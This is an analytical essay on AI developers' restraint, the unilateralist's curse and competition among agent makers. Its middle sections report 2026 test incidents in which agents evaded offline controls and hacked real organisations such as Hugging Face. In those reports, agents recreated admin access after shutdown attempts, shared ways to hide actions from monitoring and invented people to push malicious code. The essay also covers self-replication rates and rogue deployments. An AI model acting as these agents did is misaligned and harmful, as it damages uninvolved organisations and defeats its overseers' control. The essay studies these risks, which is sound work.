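Commercial interests had already reached the biologists. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Both had signed the letter calling for the pause. Yi describes the commercial race that followed, in which a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules while cloning the insulin gene. But Grace found that companies, though not bound by the NIH guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had more money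 to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply.

Berg doubted that the same approach would work as well for later disputes, which often involve economic self-interest or deep ethical disagreement. In a 2008 remark quoted by Portside, he urged publicly funded scientists to work with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard, AI developers are well past the best time to start.

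The biologists also gave up very little, since they put off two kinds of experiment for a few months and carried on with the rest of their work. The pause is evidence that a group can hold back together, but not that doing so prevented a disaster, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement to withhold one specific connection, such as unsupervised access to laboratory equipment, until a meeting on a fixed date. Arguing for a permanent limit on a product that customers already use would require other evidence.

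### Would conformity have stopped progress?

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept the papers secret.

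One answer is to include outsiders in the imagined vote, since many of them might have wanted the papers published. Bostrom and colleagues also suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, that may be because earlier societies deferred far too much to authority, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

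The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this is still true, because dissenters face lawsuits, lost promotions and worse, and a general rule of conformity would discourage them further. Its heroes include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The essay says people already understand the harms in fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, so anyone who wants restraint there should argue about those harms rather than appeal to a vague rule.

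Tubman and Schindler are poor counterexamples, because they defied people who were not trying to do what was best for everyone. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The essay is more convincing when it says that dissenters already face strong pressure to conform. But a developer that wants to connect an AI system is mostly under pressure to go ahead, from customers who will pay for the connection and rivals who may offer it first. An employee who exposes a hidden danger at an AI company has much more in common with Ellsberg than that developer does.

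Another commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which means forming and stating their own views but combining many views before taking an important action. This protects dissenters, and it also makes the vote more reliable, because a majority whose members all took their opinion from one source is little better informed than that source.

Armstrong replies that institutions often manage the curse already. Many cities could afford to spray sulfates into the atmosphere, but he thinks none is likely to do so against the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long negotiations. Market economies even depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. If they all deferred to the majority, the few good ideas would be lost along with the bad ones.

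He suggests that large technology companies need to be more careful than small ones. A large company can release a harmful product to so many people at once that regulators may struggle to withdraw it, while a small company is easier to stop later. A start-up whose agent books restaurant tables for a few hundred people hardly needs its competitors' permission. But size is a poor guide when the danger is threshold harm, because a small company with a very capable open-weight model might need as much caution as a large one.

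### When one refusal spoils a good agreement

Groups can also be too cautious. If everyone has to agree, one member who underestimates a proposal's value can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he has to stay. In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes out of national interest and sometimes, perhaps, because it thinks the resolution would do harm.

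The table shows how five developers would fare under different voting rules, with the same independent errors as before.

| Votes needed to connect | Harmful connection made (V* = −1) | Good connection blocked (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A group that expects most proposed connections to be harmful might sensibly require four of the five votes. Requiring all five would almost certainly block this harmful connection, but it would also block the good one more than half the time.

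The danger is greater when the proposal is an agreement to hold back. Suppose a shared limit on connections would be worth +1 to the world but takes effect only if every developer signs. With five developers, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 57.8 percent, and with twenty it is 96.8 percent. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, the agreement can fail because of the most pessimistic developer.

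A developer inclined to refuse should therefore discount its own estimate too. Its refusal matters only if all the others are willing to sign, which suggests that it has underestimated the agreement's value. With four developers, each should refuse only if it estimates that value at below −1, which reduces the chance of losing a good agreement from 49.9 to 8.8 percent.

The group could also stop requiring unanimity. If the agreement took effect once four of five developers had signed, the chance of losing it would fall from 57.8 to 18.1 percent. But the fifth could still connect its system, and the other four would have to decide whether holding back was still worthwhile.

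## Is one connected system enough?

When four of five developers keep to a limit and the fifth connects its system, the value of the four's restraint depends on the kind of harm. If the harm is proportional, they have prevented most of it. If it has a threshold, they have prevented none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold, because they think a single superintelligence would kill everyone.Many dangers fall somewhere between proportional and threshold harm. A connected system might be capable of an irreversible disaster but unlikely to cause one. Let q be the chance that one connected system causes such a disaster within a year. With n connected systems whose chances are independent:

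Chance of a disaster = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| q | One system connected | Ten systems connected | Share of the risk removed if nine of ten hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Anyone who says one system is enough to undo everyone's restraint is therefore claiming that q is high. If q is only 1 percent, the nine developers who hold back remove about as much of the year's risk as they would if the harm were proportional. But their protection weakens over time, because one system connected for ten years carries the same 9.6 percent risk as ten systems connected for one year.

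Nobody can measure q directly. The closest thing to evidence is a series of tests in 2026 in which AI agents reached real targets.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the agents to hack simulated targets and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

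OpenAI's case was the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for ways to cheat on a test got round the controls meant to keep them offline and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied some private data. OpenAI adds in its technical report that they also downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they compromised credentials on four other platforms.

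Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, but it still didn't know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got online, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal system. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents were online again.

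OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In these tests, a contractor's environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions said Claude was offline. In the worst intrusion, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a software package that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before the registry automatically removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

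Anthropic found all three incidents a day after it began looking, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The contractor, Irregular, had made the same kind of mistake in tests for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes a similar break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at an organisation that Meta did not name. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

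AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

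About one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic searched led to a break-in, while nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action. These rates aren't directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's test environments are offline and AISI counted failed attempts. AISI had also set a very hard task, and errors in its instructions sometimes made the task look impossible. But a model that rarely causes trouble in a closed environment may cause it often when it has open access and a task it can't complete.

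### Who bears the cost

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI says its own customers lost no data or service.

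OpenAI bore some of the losses itself, as it paused some training, moved staff to security work and delayed its research. But a developer deciding how thoroughly to seal a test has little reason to count the losses of whoever controls the websites, accounts and machines that the system might reach. Suppose an extra barrier costs 3 units and removes a 10 percent chance of an accident that would do 100 units of damage, of which only 20 would fall on the developer. The barrier is worth 10 units to everyone together but only 2 to the developer, which therefore won't pay for it.

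When other developers keep their agents offline, an attack on a given company becomes less likely, but this doesn't help a company that has already been attacked. The open-source maintainer in AISI's test had to judge a malicious contribution and the invented people vouching for it, regardless of how many other developers kept their agents offline.

### Connecting by mistake

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all meant to keep these agents offline. An agreement to isolate AI systems can therefore fail even if everyone tries to keep it.

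Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 percent chance per year of opening a connection by accident, and that the accidents are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

The chance grows quickly over several years.

| Yearly chance for each of ten developers | At least one accident in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
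| 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 64% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92% |

If a single connection were certain to cause the whole disaster, ten developers who all tried to hold back would still face an 18.3 percent chance of it in the first year. Suppose instead that harm is proportional to the number of connected systems and how long they stay connected. There would be 0.2 accidental connections a year on average, so even if each lasted all year, the expected harm would be 2 percent of the harm from ten connected systems. If each lasted eleven days, as OpenAI's second opening did before the alarm, the figure would fall to about 0.06 percent. Finding an accident quickly therefore greatly reduces harm that builds up over time, but when harm has a threshold, it helps only if somebody finds the accident before the system crosses it.

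A yearly chance of 2 percent now looks too low for brief openings during tests, since three leading developers disclosed such accidents within about three weeks. But we can't work out a reliable rate from these disclosures, because Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and developers that haven't searched their records may have had others.

The accidents weren't independent either, because three developers had used the same contractor. A shared contractor has the same effect as shared errors of judgement in the unilateralist's curse. If one contractor had a 2 percent yearly chance of putting all ten developers' systems online, the chance of at least one accident in a year would fall from 18.3 to 2 percent, but the average number of accidental connections would stay at 0.2 a year.

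Several separate barriers would lower both figures. If an opening required two independent failures, each with a 2 percent chance per year, the yearly chance for one developer would be 0.04 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten had an accident would be 0.4 percent. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. At OpenAI, agents looked for weaknesses in one barrier after another, so the barriers' failures were not independent. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore too low for a system that is trying to get out.

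Many agents can also use a single opening. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on records that OpenAI let them examine. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Counting connected developers can therefore understate harm that is proportional to the number of connected agents. If one of ten developers runs half of all agents, an accident there could do as much damage as accidents at the other nine combined.

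### Why the damage stayed limited

None of these incidents became a disaster. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its platform. It told Fortune (2026) that most of the roughly 17,600 actions it had traced failed, and that the agent sent destructive commands to the company's cloud service only as simulations. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

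But the models did not reliably restrain themselves. The oldest Anthropic model involved in the incidents recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active in the shared channel during the main attack quickly joined in.

Hugging Face also used AI in its defense. It first noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

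Open-weight models therefore give defenders a tool that no company can withhold, while also increasing the number of people who can connect a capable system. Delangue told Axios that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business is sharing open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the investigation was a real example of what he meant.

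The tests also left out protections that ordinary products have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. A careful developer's connected product is therefore much less likely to attack anyone than the agents in these tests. But the worry about a single connection is mostly about careless developers and people who strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The tests may be a fair guide to how their systems would behave.

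The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, so they do not show that people will notice and stop such incidents in future. Claude's first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. The trouble continued after August. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, drawing on Reuters, recounts that OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki to exchange ways of evading restrictions and hiding their actions. In late September, OpenAI paused the training of new models after a series of incidents with agents.

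### What would make one system enough

Proportional harm becomes threshold harm when nobody can stop what one system has started. This could happen if the system makes copies of itself that survive any attempt to shut it down, especially if they spread faster than people remove them. The system could also gain control of something so important, such as a power grid, that the first failure would do most of the damage.

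#### Lasting copies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether agents could keep running against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR as saying that such a group couldn't have withstood a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

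OpenAI's incident four months later was an unplanned test of that conclusion. The agents recovered easily from a half-hearted response. OpenAI removed their shared message channel in early July, apparently without realizing what it was, and they had built another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control again.

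A determined response worked much better. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down everything running on the main model's family, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face had weakened even before the shutdown, partly because many agents had reached the end of their test runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. OpenAI could switch the agents off because they were running on its own computers. Anthropic likewise found no case of Claude copying itself out of its test environment.

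#### Spread

The evidence on copying has changed quickly. In 2025, AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks an AI system would need to perform to copy itself and keep running. The models could do many of the tasks, such as renting computers, but not all.

In May 2026, the security lab Palisade Research reported that AI agents could break into a remote computer, install a working model there and have the new copy attack other machines. The Decoder reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, and that one chain of copies passed through Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

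The blog Live in the Future points out that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81 percent result by installing Qwen, an open-weight model, not by copying itself. The best result for a model copying its own weights was 33 percent. A closed model would have to steal its weights from its developer's servers before it could spread. The machines under attack were also vulnerable. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own.

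A simple calculation shows when spreading would matter. Suppose each copy tries to break into two computers before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each copy then produces an average of R = 2p new copies. If R is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the average number of systems it ever includes, counting the first, is:

1 / (1 − R)

With p at 33 percent, R is 0.66, so one connected system leads to an average of 2.9 in all. The harm is about three times as large but still proportional. With p at 81 percent, R is 1.62, so the tenth generation alone contains an average of about 124 copies, and later generations are larger still. The threshold is p = 50 percent, where each copy leads to an average of one more.

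These percentages come from a test environment. Real computers would usually be harder to break into, and many lack the hardware to run a large model. But by this calculation, defenders help determine whether harm has a threshold. If they fixed enough weaknesses to cut p from 81 to 40 percent, R would fall to 0.8 and the average chain would end after five systems.

Even above the line, one system might not be enough. With p at 55 percent, a chain that starts from a single system has only a 33 percent chance of continuing indefinitely, because the first few copies may all fail. If ten developers each connected a system, the chance that at least one chain continued indefinitely would be 98 percent. If nine of the ten held back, the risk would fall by about two-thirds, even though one successful chain would be unstoppable.

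#### Control of vital systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI report no case of an agent gaining control of power, water or payment systems. Some agents did reach places from which damage could have spread widely. Many people download models and datasets from Hugging Face, and anyone who installed the open-source project in AISI's test could have received the malicious code. In both cases, the damage would have spread through software people already trusted, without the agent having to copy itself.

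The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't support the claim that one connected system like those in these tests would undo everyone else's restraint. The agents did real damage to a few organisations, and a determined effort stopped them. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue about a far more capable system that, by assumption, nobody could switch off.

The finding is also unlikely to stay valid for long. In its report on February and March, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to soon match the abilities of the agents in its incident. Evaluators may be late to notice when one system becomes enough. METR's study period ended almost four months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the internal model that led the attack began the relevant training only in May or June.

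## Do rivals follow when one developer connects?

If no single system can do all the damage, it matters how many developers connect theirs, and one developer's decision may influence the rest. Suppose the first connected agent brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 3. Each later agent adds another harm of 3 but little new benefit, because customers already have a product that does the job. If each of nine rivals follows with probability f, the first connection is worth:

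5 − 3(1 + 9f) = 2 − 27f

Without followers it is worth +2, but the value falls below zero once f exceeds 2/27, or about 7 percent.

This calculation includes only connections that the first one causes, so it excludes rivals that would have connected anyway, as the replaceability argument assumes they would. If several companies make the same connection at about the same time, that doesn't show that the first caused the rest. They may have reacted to one another, or all responded to something else, such as requests from the same customers or a better generation of models.

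### From reading the web to acting on it

OpenAI gave a language model live access to the web in 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the company's GPT-3 model to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Microsoft's Bing, follow existing links, scroll and quote passages. Human judges preferred its best answers 56 percent of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task.

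WebGPT could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues explained that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever discovered it. They thought WebGPT was far too weak to get around the limit. But they thought that the more capable a model is, the more evidence of safety its developers should need before giving it web access, even during training.

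Two years later OpenAI launched plug-ins for the much more capable GPT-4. It still kept its own tools read-only or offline, but it let other companies' plug-ins act for users. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), dated 23 March, offered some evidence of safety, though OpenAI itself decided whether that evidence was good enough. OpenAI's testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety limits, and the company used those findings to restrict the plug-ins and release them gradually.

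OpenAI wrote that users had been asking for plug-ins since ChatGPT's launch and that many programmers were already experimenting with similar ideas. It did not mention pressure from a rival, though it credited earlier models that could read from the web, including DeepMind's GopherCite, Meta's BlenderBot 2 and Google's LaMDA. Because several laboratories had worked on reading the web before 2023, it is hard to pick out one leader whom the others followed.

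#### Anthropic's link to Zapier

The move from letting models read to letting them act looks more like a case of one developer following another. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its language model access to Zapier, a service through which it could act in more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* that OpenAI's decision had likely put pressure on Anthropic.

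If Anthropic had been equally likely to launch on any day of the year, the chance of its launch falling in the week after OpenAI's would have been 7 in 365, or about 2 percent. A coincidence would be less surprising than that figure suggests, because people notice launches that fall close together and forget the many that don't.

Besides competitive pressure, Zapier's own plans to link its service to language models could also explain both launches, since it was among the first companies to make a plug-in for OpenAI. Anthropic may also have started work before OpenAI's announcement, because a week is very little time to conceive and build such a product. In that case, the announcement could have hurried the launch without causing it.

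A first connection can also make later ones easier. The Center for AI Safety warned that other models, including less safe ones, could use the infrastructure built for OpenAI's plug-ins. Once a travel site has built an interface for one AI system, a second developer needs much less work to connect its own. The second developer might then connect even if it had lost no customers to the first.

### Eighteen days offline

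OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent worked on each task in a separate cloud sandbox that held the user's code and any software the user had installed there beforehand. OpenAI cut the sandbox off from the internet before the agent started work.

OpenAI published its reasons for keeping Codex offline on the same day, 16 May 2025, in its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card*. According to the addendum, a user might ask a connected Codex to attack a website, or Codex might flood a site with requests by mistake or destroy data in a remote database. It might also read a web page with planted instructions and leak the user's code. Codex ignored 98 percent of planted instructions in OpenAI's test, but if an attack did succeed, an offline agent would have no way to send the code to the attacker.

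OpenAI let Codex users turn on internet access on 3 June, 18 days after launch. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes Sam Altman's announcement that access was off by default, that there were "complex tradeoffs", and that people should read about the risks carefully. Users could restrict Codex to approved sites and to requests that only read from them. Willison thought this sensible, but noted that the standard list of approved sites contained 71 addresses, any of which might provide a way to leak data.

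OpenAI's new guidance still warned users about planted instructions and stolen code, but each customer now decided whether to accept those risks. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, the number of actors rose from one company to everyone who subscribed to Codex. Customers bear much of the loss if their own code leaks, but their choice can also harm others, for example if Codex floods a stranger's website with requests.

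The change is hard to attribute to a rival. Programmers have obvious reasons to want a connected agent, which can look up documentation or download missing software. The change also came so soon after the launch that OpenAI had probably begun preparing the option beforehand. The case is good evidence that a limit on a popular product may not last long, but weak evidence that competition removes such limits.

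### A crowded market for agents

By the end of 2025, many companies were selling agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent ones, using public information. They range from chatbots with tools to agents that run a browser or automate office work. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 or gave them major new abilities to act.

A wave like this could come from companies copying one another, or from better models making agents practical for everyone at once. An index of agents on the market can also make it look as if every company joined in, because it leaves out those that decided against selling one.

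Joining in had become easier. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting agents to tools, and almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company can therefore sell an agent without training its own model. Many of the apparent followers are thus customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those three companies could limit what the agents do. Several Chinese developers use their own models, so such limits wouldn't affect them.

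Few developers have published the kind of evidence that the WebGPT researchers wanted. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety reports about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, and found them for only four of 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and only the same four of those had published safety tests of how they behave as agents.

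Developers may have run tests they didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information. They gave companies four weeks to correct it, and only four companies sent substantive comments. But unpublished tests can't reassure a rival. A developer deciding whether to hold back can see that a competitor's agent books flights and sends messages, but often can't see how carefully the competitor tested it.

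### OpenClaw and the companies that copied it

The clearest case of rivals following began with OpenClaw, an agent made by the independent Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, which became hugely popular early in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as an "always on" digital employee that runs on the user's own computer and can manage email. Its code is open source, so anyone can download and change it. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) explains that a program on the user's device connects to email, calendars and other services, and passes the relevant information to whichever AI model the user has chosen. The user can change the model with a single typed command.

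OpenClaw's access depends on what its user connects to it. Tom's Hardware warned that, with enough apps and services connected, it could have almost complete access to a person's digital life without proper authentication.

Large companies responded within weeks. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported on 15 February that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. Nvidia announced NemoClaw, an agent built on OpenClaw with added security and privacy tools. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people send instructions from a phone to a Claude agent working on their desktop computer. *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw* (Jones, 2026) describes both companies as rushing. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told Jones that customers wanted the company to make its own OpenClaw.

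The response in China was even broader. According to CNA's *Chinese tech giants wade into OpenClaw frenzy*, Baidu announced a family of OpenClaw agents in March for computers, phones, cloud services and smart speakers. Tencent had already held an installation session at its headquarters, where people queued to get the software despite concerns about its security. FitzGerald writes that nearly every major Chinese technology company launched an equivalent, such as Xiaomi's Miclaw, Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw. By May, Google was testing a personal agent called Remy with its employees and Meta was developing one called Hatch, according to American reports cited in tportal's *Nova utrka u umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

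A shared cause can't easily explain all this. Better models may have made such agents possible, but they don't explain why companies built on OpenClaw's code and borrowed its name. Smith's answer also provides a motive, since customers had seen the product and asked for one like it. For Anthropic, though, OpenClaw probably sped up existing plans. The company had added automation tools for nontechnical users to its Claude Cowork product around January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI extends Codex with productivity tools for nontechnical users* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the same for Codex five months later.

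| Earlier move | Later move | Gap | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plug-ins, March 2023 | Anthropic's link to Zapier | About a week | Zapier worked with both companies |
| Anthropic's tools for nontechnical users, about January 2026 | OpenAI's similar tools, June 2026 | Five months | Both companies wanted customers who aren't programmers |
| OpenClaw's rise, early 2026 | Baidu's OpenClaw agents, March 2026 | Weeks to a few months | Better models made such agents practical |

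We can't tell from these cases how often rivals follow, because reporters cover launches and seldom cover products a company decided not to build.

OpenClaw also shows a weakness in any agreement confined to the leading AI companies. If those companies had all promised not to offer an always-on agent with access to personal accounts, Steinberger could still have released one, and users could have run it with an open-weight model. The companies would have had to keep their promise while customers asked why an independent programmer could offer such an agent and the companies couldn't.

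Some followers were less open than OpenClaw. Nvidia added protections, Google kept its agent in-house while testing it, and Alibaba launched a related product, Wukong, by invitation only. As with browser agents, safer products can still increase total harm by attracting new users. Baidu's version for smart speakers could bring OpenClaw to people who would find it too difficult to set up an agent on their own computer.

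#### A customer that wants fewer limits

A single powerful customer can also put pressure on a developer. In 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. According to a headline beside The News International's *OpenClaw could mark the 'Android moment' for future of AI agents*, Anthropic sought a legal pause on a Pentagon decision about supply-chain risk. Findings of this kind can shut a company out of defence work.

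Whether a refusal like Anthropic's achieves anything depends on the terms the next supplier accepts. If a rival agrees to the uses that the first company refused, the refusal has only changed who supplies the customer. If the rival insists on the same limits, the limits still apply, even though the first company has lost the business. A rival signing a contract would therefore not be enough to show that the refusal was pointless.

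### An experiment with people

Outsiders rarely know what a company would have done if its rival had held back, but researchers running an experiment can at least record every move and its order. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

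In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

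The winner could suffer a "setback" and lose all the points from the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table gives a player's expected points if both players choose the same option in every round.

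| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, a player who must choose between these two plans does best by matching the rival, as in the assurance game.

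Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which made Unsafe more tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move gave a half-step lead, enough to win the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, that move carried only a 6.7 percent chance of the setback, and the expected result was about 103 points. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the expected result was still about 99 points, far more than the 59 from always choosing Safe.

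#### What the researchers expected and what they found

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent. People's choices in a separate gambling task also didn't predict how they would play the race, as the researchers had expected they would.

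The 10 percent group was added afterwards, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is hard to interpret because they took part at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans were 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical models, the coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, for players who had just chosen Safe themselves in a roughly level race. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 64 percent. This is the most relevant result on whether rivals follow, but it came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their predictions had failed.

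The effect was weaker in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, with a coefficient of 0.28, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In that model, the same player's chance would rise only to about 57 percent. The model gives each pair of players its own baseline, so it can attribute part of the similarity between partners to the pair itself. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic follow each other, since two parties can behave alike without either one following the other.

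The evidence that people took more risks when behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left each player's first move out of the model. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more careful when they were ahead.

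The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe was unlikely to hurt a player who was losing badly. A struggling AI company doesn't have this protection, because it can be sued if its agent leaks customers' data, even if it has the smallest share of the market.

#### Following can spread restraint too

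If players tend to copy Unsafe choices, they may also copy Safe ones. The researchers explored this with a computer model of four strategies. One always chose Safe and another always chose Unsafe. The other two copied the opponent's previous move, with one starting on Safe and the other on Unsafe.

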